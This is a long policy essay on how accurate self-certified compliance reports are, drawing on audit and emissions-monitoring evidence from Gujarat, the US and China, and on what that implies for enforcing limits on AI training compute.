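# How accurate self-certification regimes are, and whether they could enforce limits on AI training compute

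## Self-certification, false reports and compute limits

Under self-certification, a regulated firm formally declares that it complies with a rule, and the authority relies on the declaration unless it decides to check. Car makers, exporters, factory owners and chief executives all sign such declarations, and AI developers could soon join them. Some proposals for slowing AI would forbid training runs above a certain size, and the cheapest way to enforce such a ban is to have each developer sign a statement that none of its runs exceeded the limit. No such limit is in force, so AI has no track record showing how far to believe these statements. In several other industries, someone later took measurements that showed how accurate the declarations were.

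### Other ways of finding out

An authority has three alternatives to taking a firm's word. It can send its own inspectors, who don't answer to the firm but cost money and have to learn how the firm works. It can require a check by a third-party auditor, whose independence depends a good deal on who chooses and pays it. Or it can meter the regulated quantity, as a sensor in a chimney records sulphur dioxide hour by hour. Metering doesn't depend on anyone's signature, but somebody can tamper with the meter. Most real systems combine these methods with self-certification. A company signs a report, some of its figures come from meters, and an auditor or inspector checks a few of them.

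The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, chips that attest to what they computed, and protection for whistleblowers as ways to verify AI development. The board says self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, but expects it to be among the early steps because sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware. It also describes an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the company that supplies the computers verifies the notice before granting access. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres, because it is then its own supplier.

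### What the developer would be certifying

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. In a training run, many chips work for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Training compute is the total number of FLOP they perform, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, defines FLOPs as operations "per second" and then uses them as totals.

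Anyone drafting a declaration has to distinguish total compute from computing speed. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second reaches a total of 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days, and one a tenth as fast gets there in just under four months. A limit on the total would apply to both, while a limit on speed could miss the slower one. The total also depends on what is counted. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

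A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, while a compute cap is an amount that a developer may not exceed. The laws in force contain only thresholds. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. It uses 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heavier duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois has adopted the same 10²⁶ figure in a law that takes effect in January 2027. That law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate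 Frontier AI*. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds may continue training if it fulfills the resulting duties.

Compute caps have only been proposed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* mentions tiered schemes that would ban development and deployment above an upper threshold, with narrow exceptions such as one for a multinational safety consortium. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a 15% cap in November 2026 on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Their cap would not limit the size of any single training run.

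A developer gains more by hiding a training run that exceeds a cap than by hiding one that exceeds a threshold. Hiding a run above a threshold avoids some evaluations, reports and perhaps an audit, whereas hiding one above a cap lets the developer keep a model that its honest competitors may not build. Compliance with today's thresholds would therefore be weak evidence that developers would comply with a cap.

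### When a lie pays

Economists have a simple way of putting this. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Applied to a firm, let G be what it gains by breaking the rule and lying about it, p the detection probability (the chance that the authority discovers the false declaration and proves it), and F the penalty that follows. A purely self-interested firm complies only if

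pF > G.

With p = 0.1, F must exceed ten times G. If a run above the cap is worth $200 million to a developer, the penalty must be more than $2 billion, or more than $20 billion with p = 0.01.

Current penalties are far below that scale. SB 53 forbids large developers from misstating their compliance with their own safety frameworks, and PolicyRisk gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation, which lawmakers had cut from $10 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must wait for press reports, tips or the attorney general's suspicions. If p were 0.1, one false statement would carry an expected fine of at most $100,000. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training compute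 cost at least $100 million. Fines for several violations would add up, and a scandal would also hurt the company, but a fine of this size will not decide whether a company tells the truth about a training run that expensive.

Raising F costs the state little, but raising p is expensive because the state has to pay inspectors. Becker therefore argued for the largest possible fine and only occasional checks. There are several reasons not to rely on this argument for compute limits.

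Many firms comply even when pF is well below G, because their engineers would refuse to falsify a log or because nobody at the firm thinks of the rule as optional. The formula describes firms that do see the rule as optional, so it overstates how much lying there will be. It also treats p and F as interchangeable, since doubling either doubles the product. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally disagree, believing that a change in the probability of conviction affects offenders more than a change in the punishment.

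Bankruptcy limits F. A developer with $1 billion in assets cannot pay a $2 billion fine, whatever the statute provides. If its G is $200 million, the authority has to raise p above 0.2, because a larger fine cannot make up for a lower p.

Fines cannot undo deaths, and American state laws on advanced AI use at least 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage as marks of a catastrophe. The standard model, in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), assumes that the largest possible fine is at least as big as the harm. A footnote explains that this rules out cases where the best detection policy is to examine everybody. The assumption looks wrong for a cap meant to prevent disasters, so examining everybody becomes a serious option. That would be hopeless for income tax but less so for very large training runs, which are far fewer. CSIS found three models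 above 10²⁶ FLOP in the estimates of the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Examining everybody still does not make p equal to 1, because examiners make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell also show how these mistakes weaken deterrence. If p now stands for the chance of an examination, and an examination misses a real violation with probability q₀ and wrongly condemns an honest firm with probability q₁, the deterrent shrinks from pF to pF(1 − q₀ − q₁). An auditor who misses 40% of breaches and falsely accuses 10% of honest firms therefore halves the deterrent. False accusations count because a firm that may be punished even if it obeys has less to gain from obeying.

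### Why confession should be cheaper

So far the firm has had two choices, to obey or to break the rule and lie, but it could also break the rule and confess. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator confesses when the certain fine for confessing is no more than p times the fine for getting caught. If the fine for a concealed breach is $2 billion and p is 0.1, a risk-neutral developer will confess if the fine for confessing is at most $200 million. If the fine is $2 billion either way, it will confess only if discovery is certain.

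On this model, a 90% discount does not make firms more likely to break the rule, because a violator who kept quiet already faced an expected loss of $200 million and one who confesses pays the same amount for certain. The authority saves the cost of examining firms that have already confessed. If 20 of 100 firms have broken the rule and the authority examines a tenth of those that have not confessed, it carries out ten examinations on average when no one confesses and eight when all 20 violators do, which is a modest saving. Firms that dislike risk also gain, since they replace an uncertain penalty with a certain one. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report of something like a toxic spill can help to contain the damage, and an early report of an oversized training run might do the same.

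Under this scheme, the authority can also use firms' reports to decide whom to examine. When breaches come in several sizes, Kaplow and Shavell show that firms reporting no breach need the most checking. Let M be the maximum fine, R the fine for confessing to the worst breach, and r the fine for whatever a particular firm reports. The authority should examine that firm with probability (R − r)/(M − r). Suppose M is 100 and R is 20. A firm that reports no breach pays nothing, so r = 0 and the authority should examine it with probability 20/100, or 20%. For a firm that confesses to a middling breach and pays 10, the probability is 10/90, or about 11%. For a firm that confesses to the worst breach, it is zero, since the firm has no worse breach to hide. A certificate stating that no run exceeded the limit is a report of no breach.

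In the model, everyone ends up reporting truthfully. Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why this does not happen in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, which they think is common. Some violators know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. Others misjudge the risk or do not know they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is regulated.

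### Error, gaming and lying

That last firm has signed something untrue without lying. A developer could easily make a similar honest mistake with compute by adding up the FLOP wrongly or leaving out a stage of training that the rule includes. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill's ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

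A firm that games a limit legally makes a true declaration, but it arranges its work so that the number stays under the limit while the activity that worried lawmakers goes ahead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes two methods that could make this possible. Developers can apply techniques after pre-training, many of which improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. They can also shift compute from training to use, letting a smaller model run for longer on each question. If the cap counts only pre-training, both methods are lawful. Changing the measure may not help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) replied in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity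 as a pacing proposal* that developers could game those limits too.

A firm lies when it makes a declaration it knows is untrue. A developer could lie about compute by declaring too low a figure for a training run (an under-reported run) or by never mentioning the run (an undeclared run). False certification is slightly broader than lying, because it also covers a firm that should have known its declaration was untrue.

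Error, gaming and fraud need largely different remedies. Clear counting rules and staff training reduce error. Gaming is legal, so heavier fines do nothing to stop it, and only a better rule will. Fraud calls for detection and punishment. An authority that mistakes error for fraud will punish confused firms and teach other firms to report as little as possible.

### How anyone can know

The most direct way to test a declaration is to have someone with no stake in the result measure the same thing again. Repeating this across many declarations gives a false-compliance rate, which is the share of declarations of compliance that the second measurement finds in breach. The denominator includes only firms that declared compliance. If 30 firms out of 100 are in breach and 10 of them admit it, 90 firms have declared compliance and 20 of those declarations are false, so the rate is 22%. Re-measurement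 alone cannot distinguish errors from lies, but the pattern of discrepancies can help. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true value. Reported figures that are nearly always too low, or that cluster just under the limit, suggest that someone is choosing them deliberately.

How an authority chooses which declarations to re-measure matters as much as how it re-measures them. Inspectors usually go where they suspect trouble, so their findings apply to the firms they suspect. In a random audit, the authority picks its targets by lot, so the results apply to everyone who filed, within a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

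Even careful audits miss some frauds, so researchers have to estimate these indirectly. One method is to find an event that exposed a group of firms to unusually close scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If three times as much fraud came to light in that group as among similar firms, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most about a third of the fraud. The estimate holds only if the two groups were equally honest beforehand, which is often hard to show.

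Counting prosecutions is the easiest way to measure false declarations, but also the worst. In Becker's notation, the number of convictions equals the number of offences times p, the probability that an offence leads to a conviction. Twelve convictions in a year could mean 24 offences if the authority catches half of them, or 600 if it catches one in fifty. Convictions can even rise while lying falls. Suppose new inspectors raise p from 0.02 to 0.1 and false declarations drop from 600 to 300. Convictions then rise from 12 to 30. Prosecutors also have to prove what a firm knew, so many false declarations end in a settlement or a quiet correction and are never counted.

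Methods that start from declarations will not find an undeclared training run. To find one, an authority has to identify where a run could have happened, using sources such as data centres, chip purchases and electricity bills, and then check what the computers there were used for.

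## Gujarat: who pays the pollution auditor

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat, a state in western India, went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. A year later, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a third-party auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the results of a study that four economists ran between 2009 and 2011. They checked how accurate the reports were by having someone else measure the same pollution, and they changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half the plants.

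### Auditors that the plants hired

Under the court's scheme, a plant picked an audit firm, agreed a price and paid it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

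These rules left the conflict of interest in place. An auditor could lose a client by reporting that its plant exceeded the limit, and a reputation for leniency would attract more clients. The board thought the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the scheme, complaining that they had to pay for reports the board never used. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

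Audits often sold for less than a full audit cost to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300) could buy a report, and plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average. A full audit of a typical textile plant, including three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000. An auditor who charged 24,000 and did all the work would have lost 16,000 rupees on each client, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Low fees also drive out honest competitors, who would have to charge more for a report that might get the client into trouble. A regulator can look for this problem by collecting invoices, without taking samples.

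### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Working with the board, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew back-checks would happen but not where. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000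 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check. If the draws were independent, an auditor who invented the figures for ten visits had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-measured. The researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year, although auditors may have expected to lose future work.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of the plants still under the old system. The board never saw the results, and they did not affect anyone's pay, so they show how auditors behaved when they did not expect to be checked.

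### False readings and bunching

The gap was widest for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Honest readings could also bunch if plants saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or if officials friendly to industry had set the limit slightly above what most plants already emitted. But in either case, the back-checks would have bunched too.

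Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors had reported. This error would be expected if auditors skipped the sampling and wrote down a safe number for every plant, since an auditor who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have no reason to make a clean one look worse.

A cluster of declared compute totals just under a cap would be harder to interpret than a cluster of pollution readings just under a limit. A factory has trouble landing just below a limit on purpose because its emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can legally plan a training run to stop just under a cap.

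The table below shows the results across all the pollutants in the main comparison. The new-system figures and the auditors' shares in the last two rows are approximate because they come from combining estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
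| All readings within the limit, auditors | 84.5% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, back-checks | 56% | 61.5% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system called 84.5% of readings compliant, so about 34% of their compliant reports were false. For particulates, the share was at least 56%. Under the new system, about 8% of compliant reports were false. Auditors still misreported some readings, placing 39% of plants just under the particulate limit when back-checks found 14% there.

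Plants may have caused part of the original gap. They knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but they had no warning of back-checks. This cannot explain most of the gap, because plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap there nearly closed.

About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either system. These missing reports are comparable to undeclared training runs. After the researchers adjusted their sample so that the plants that filed resembled the whole group, the drop in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

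### The same auditors under both systems

The reform seems to have changed how audit firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest firms. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a new-system plant than at an old-system one. When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, the difference was in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

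The audit firms evidently knew how to report a breach, and they did so more often when the plant could not choose or pay them. Higher income is also a poor explanation for the difference, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all of its clients. Striking off the worst auditors would therefore have done little good if their replacements had worked on the old terms.

Carbon offset markets have a similar problem. A company pays for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own, and the project chooses and pays the auditor who vouches for those cuts. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. They also examined 95 projects that earlier work had found to overstate their benefits significantly, and found that 64% of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest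 registry, had been involved (Transparency International U.S., *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM*, 2025). Because they started from known failures, this figure does not show how often offset audits fail, but it does suggest that the failures were not confined to a few firms.

### Why the dirtiest plants cut most

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants, leaving out those in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, it was 203 milligrams per litre. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations is therefore about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than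 the limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports an overall cut of 28%.

Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%. The reductions were in roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and plants slightly over the limit mostly stayed there.

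The board's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit made detection more likely for every plant in breach, but it raised the expected penalty much more for the worst polluters. A plant 20% over the limit therefore had little reason to buy new equipment, even if its auditor reported the truth.

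The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reporting improved. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. They defend the uncapped estimate because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

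### Which change did the work

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the 80% drop in false reports can only be attributed to all four combined. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. A fixed fee would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they still chose their own, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

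A higher fee alone would probably not have worked either. The researchers estimate that proper sampling added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only about 21,000. An auditor who expected no back-checks could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing numbers.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused part of the jump. Other parts of the new system also worked, since its auditors had reported higher readings from the first months, before accuracy pay began.

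A later reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets, until a 2011 law required a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to below 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

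The effects were larger where the old auditors had been at greater risk of capture, for instance because they lived locally. This supports the idea that how auditors are assigned matters even when they aren't paid for accuracy. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances and did not separately measure the auditors' honesty, and Italian auditors also advise the towns they check, which Gujarat's pollution auditors do only in passing. Vannutelli also found larger effects with more expert auditors, so random assignment may work less well when it selects someone who knows too little. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

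### How far the result travels

Gujarat's regulator punished polluters when it had evidence. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had the utilities cut off at almost 10%. Accurate reports would change less where nobody acts on them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

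The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors paid by the plant, and called the old system a straw man. The direction of the result was easy to guess, but its size was not. The old system was hardly a straw man, since the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. The blogger disputes this too, citing random, independent audits of small public works such as school buildings in some Indian states.

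### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to agree to any change. The new rules took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee.

Gujarat did not adopt the back-checks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from an organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure the pollution. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. India's national auditor, CAG, later also described a scheme in which the board assigns the auditors and scrutinises their reports. Without back-checks, the board cannot calculate the accuracy-based pay that the researchers tested. Gujarat therefore adopted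 about half of the package, and the experiment does not show how much of the 80% improvement that half can produce.

Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but did not adopt it. Neither state had a court order or an existing group of auditors to build on. As of 2019, according to 3ie, both states required plants only to certify their own compliance once a year.

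In August 2025 the Indian government also issued national rules, the Environment Audit Rules, which create a register of certified auditors and provide for assigning them at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis in Law and Other Things, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In June 2026 the environment minister presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

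## Reported emissions checked against instruments

Gujarat's auditors visited each plant on about three days a year. American power plants continuously measure the emissions from their chimneys, using monitors that they own and run, and send the readings to the government. Companies that publish a carbon footprint mostly use a looser method, calculating much of it from fuel bills, production records and standard conversion factors. In both cases the firm writes its own report, but researchers can compare some of these reports with readings from satellites and other instruments that the firm doesn't control.

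### Monitors in the chimney

Congress set up the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. For sulphur dioxide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives plants tradable allowances, and at the end of each year a plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that trading needs accurate measurement so that an allowance is worth the same everywhere. If a plant emits 10,000 tons but its monitor reads 10% low, it needs only 9,000 allowances and can sell the other 1,000.

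The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) describes how plants test their monitors. Every day, the plant feeds the monitor gas of two known concentrations and records the error. Every quarter, it repeats the test with three concentrations spread across the monitor's range. Once or twice a year, testers measure the chimney gas by a separate, approved method and compare the results with the monitor's readings. The plant files its data through EPA software that runs thousands of automatic checks and blocks any file with a critical error.

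The simplest way for a plant to hide a day of high emissions would be to switch off its monitor. *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), discourages this by requiring the plant to fill each missing hour with a substitute value, which rises as the monitor's reliability record gets worse.

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
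|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | At least the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | At least the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration |

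The 90th percentile is a level that only one hour in ten exceeded. A plant could still hide a spike of a few hours by losing the data for those hours, since the rule would fill the gap with the ordinary readings before and after it. But a plant that runs all year falls below 95% data availability after losing 438 hours, or about 18 days, so it can't do this often.

An authority could treat gaps in a data centre's records the same way, by assuming that every chip ran at full speed. For a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, one unlogged day would add 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the declared total, about 9% of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap.

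A plant that ends the year short of allowances owes a penalty "without demand", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). For 2026 the penalty is $5,200 per excess ton, whether the breach is large or small, and the plant must also give up extra allowances. The EPA doesn't have to prove intent or decide whether the case is worth pursuing. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, mostly left small breaches alone.

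However, the charge applies to the tons that the plant reports, so on its own it would give plants a reason to report fewer. Allowance trading reduces this temptation because a plant with high emissions can legally buy allowances from someone else before the deadline. If it reports those emissions truthfully, it pays the market price for the allowances it needs and breaks no rule.

### Perfect compliance, on the plants' own figures

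In 2022, all facilities in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances to cover their emissions, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023). The power sector emitted 852,000 tons of sulphur dioxide that year, 93% less than in 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). Several later rules also contributed to the fall.

The 100% compliance figure comes from comparing allowances with reported tons. A plant with a doctored monitor would count as compliant, so the figure doesn't measure the false-compliance rate.

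The EPA Office of Inspector General came closer to testing the reports themselves when it recalculated more than 234,000 monitor test results from a random sample of 77 generating units, covering January 2016 to March 2018. Every pass or fail the plants had reported matched the underlying numbers. In 2.4% of cases the plant had named the wrong one of two acceptable standards, but this didn't affect whether the monitor passed. The plants had also supplied the underlying numbers, so the check was good evidence that they had done the arithmetic correctly but only weak evidence against fraud, since invented figures would also have matched if they were consistent.

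Finding out more requires a visit to the plant, and visits were rare. Between January 2016 and June 2018 the EPA carried out field audits at 16 of the more than 1,200 facilities in the programme. At that rate, auditing every facility once would take about 190 years, though the EPA mainly chose large emitters, so they were more likely to be audited. Nine of the ten state agencies that the inspectors contacted did no such audits. The 16 visits produced 50 recommendations, nearly all about problems that could not have been found in the electronic data. Most concerned out-of-date plans, incomplete maintenance logs and mistakes in filling data gaps.

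In 2009, the Inspector General found that the EPA could not be reasonably sure that the bottled gases used to calibrate the monitors matched their labels. If a label is wrong, a monitor can pass its daily test and still misread the chimney's emissions. The EPA responded with a programme to have laboratories check the gases.

Prosecutors have proved deliberate tampering at least once. From 2008 to March 2011, a technician at the Berkshire power plant in Massachusetts, acting on orders from senior managers, adjusted the monitors to give low readings for nitrogen oxides, according to *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). The aim was to delay repairs and hide breaches of the plant's permit, not to save sulphur allowances. The initial adjustments were too small to set off any alarm. The technician's supervisor had the adjustments removed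 before independent audits in the summers of 2009 and 2010 and restored after each one.

The plant's owner and operator paid $7.25 million in fines, penalties and other payments. Utility Dive reported that the federal energy regulator was pursuing the plant over related false statements, and that its order followed a tip. The yearly audits had missed the tampering because the plant knew when they would happen.

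One case cannot show how often plants misreport their emissions, and neither can 16 audits of plants that the EPA picked for their size and other risk factors. Confidence in the American figures therefore depends mostly on how well the programme is designed. Researchers have tested China's monitors, which work on a similar principle, more rigorously.

### China's tighter limits

By the end of 2013, China had told 14,410 firms to publish hourly readings from automatic monitors. In July 2014, it lowered its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings around the deadline with observations from a NASA satellite.

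The researchers had monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in a column of air, whatever its source, so they averaged its readings over a 35-kilometre circle around each plant and kept only the 35 plants that accounted for at least half of the generating capacity in their circle.

Where the new limit was 200, the plants' monitors showed a fall of about 28%, and the satellite showed a fall of about 19%. Even if the monitors were accurate, the satellite would show a smaller fall because it also measured sulphur dioxide from other sources. Among plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two falls were almost identical. Where the new limit was 50, the monitors showed a fall of about 40%, but the satellite showed no change.

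Some plants facing the hardest limit probably reported cuts they hadn't made. Karplus and colleagues also looked at periods, averaging 19 days, when monitors recorded nothing because, according to the plants, their pollution controls weren't working properly. In key regions, the plants' reported compliance improved substantially after a few weeks of missing data, but it hardly changed elsewhere. In the United States, a gap that long would have been filled with some of the plant's worst readings.

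The comparison in key regions covers fewer than ten plants, judging by the number of monthly observations, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20%. Rising pollution from nearby factories could also have hidden a real improvement at the plants. The researchers found no such rise, but they checked with the factories' own monitors, which might have the same fault.

Karplus and colleagues point out that, instead of tampering with monitors, plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers that had none. Every published reading would then be correct, but a plant's total pollution would be much higher than the readings implied. A developer could similarly move a training run to machines that its declaration doesn't cover.

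Many plants did report their own breaches. In key regions, the share of hours in which plants reported meeting the limit dropped from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, and nearly half of the plants there were still not complying in June 2016. Plants that felt free to invent their readings would be unlikely to have published these breaches. The researchers conclude that manipulation was "far from universal" but may have grown as compliance became harder and more expensive.

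China's penalties made this worse. Historically, a plant paid less for falsifying data than for exceeding the limit, so a purely self-interested plant that exceeded the limit would have lied even if it was certain to be caught. This is the reverse of Kaplow and Shavell's discount, which lowers the penalty for violators who confess.

### When officials lost control of the readings

Chinese city governments had a similar temptation, since they reported on air-quality targets set by the central government. The central government suspected tampering, so it automated the monitoring of city air. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after the day of the switch. Automation would not itself change the air that day, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would suggest that the earlier figures were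 wrong.

Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, the particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed up. Cities had previously been reporting about three-quarters of the later level. According to the American Economic Association's account of the study, the estimates showed an increase in more than 70% of cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33, which suggests that underreporting was widespread.

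Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities, which would be hard to explain if new equipment simply read higher than old equipment. The suspects were officials rather than companies, and they had promotions or budgets to think about more than fines. Still, unlike the power-plant data, the study isolates what happened when people with a stake in the number had fewer chances to alter it.

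### Carbon reports without a meter

A company's direct emissions, which accountants call scope 1, come from its own sites and vehicles. Few companies measure all of them. They typically estimate them by multiplying an activity, such as litres of diesel burned, by a standard factor. Because several methods and sets of factors are approved, the same fuel bills can give significantly different totals, and a company can choose the combination that gives the lowest total without breaking a rule. According to Harvard Kennedy School, no US federal law has required these company-wide disclosures, and companies have faced little accountability for mistakes.

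Mistakes are common in the emissions figures that companies report. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, describes a paper in *Nature Climate Change* by three researchers from Harvard and the University of Michigan. They examined reports that 724 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, published between 2010 and 2024. Companies later changed 58% of the figures, usually upwards. In an earlier version of the paper, *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, the understated emissions were more than twice the overstated ones. Neither changes in measurement method nor assurance, a check of the figures by an outside firm, explained which figures a company revised.

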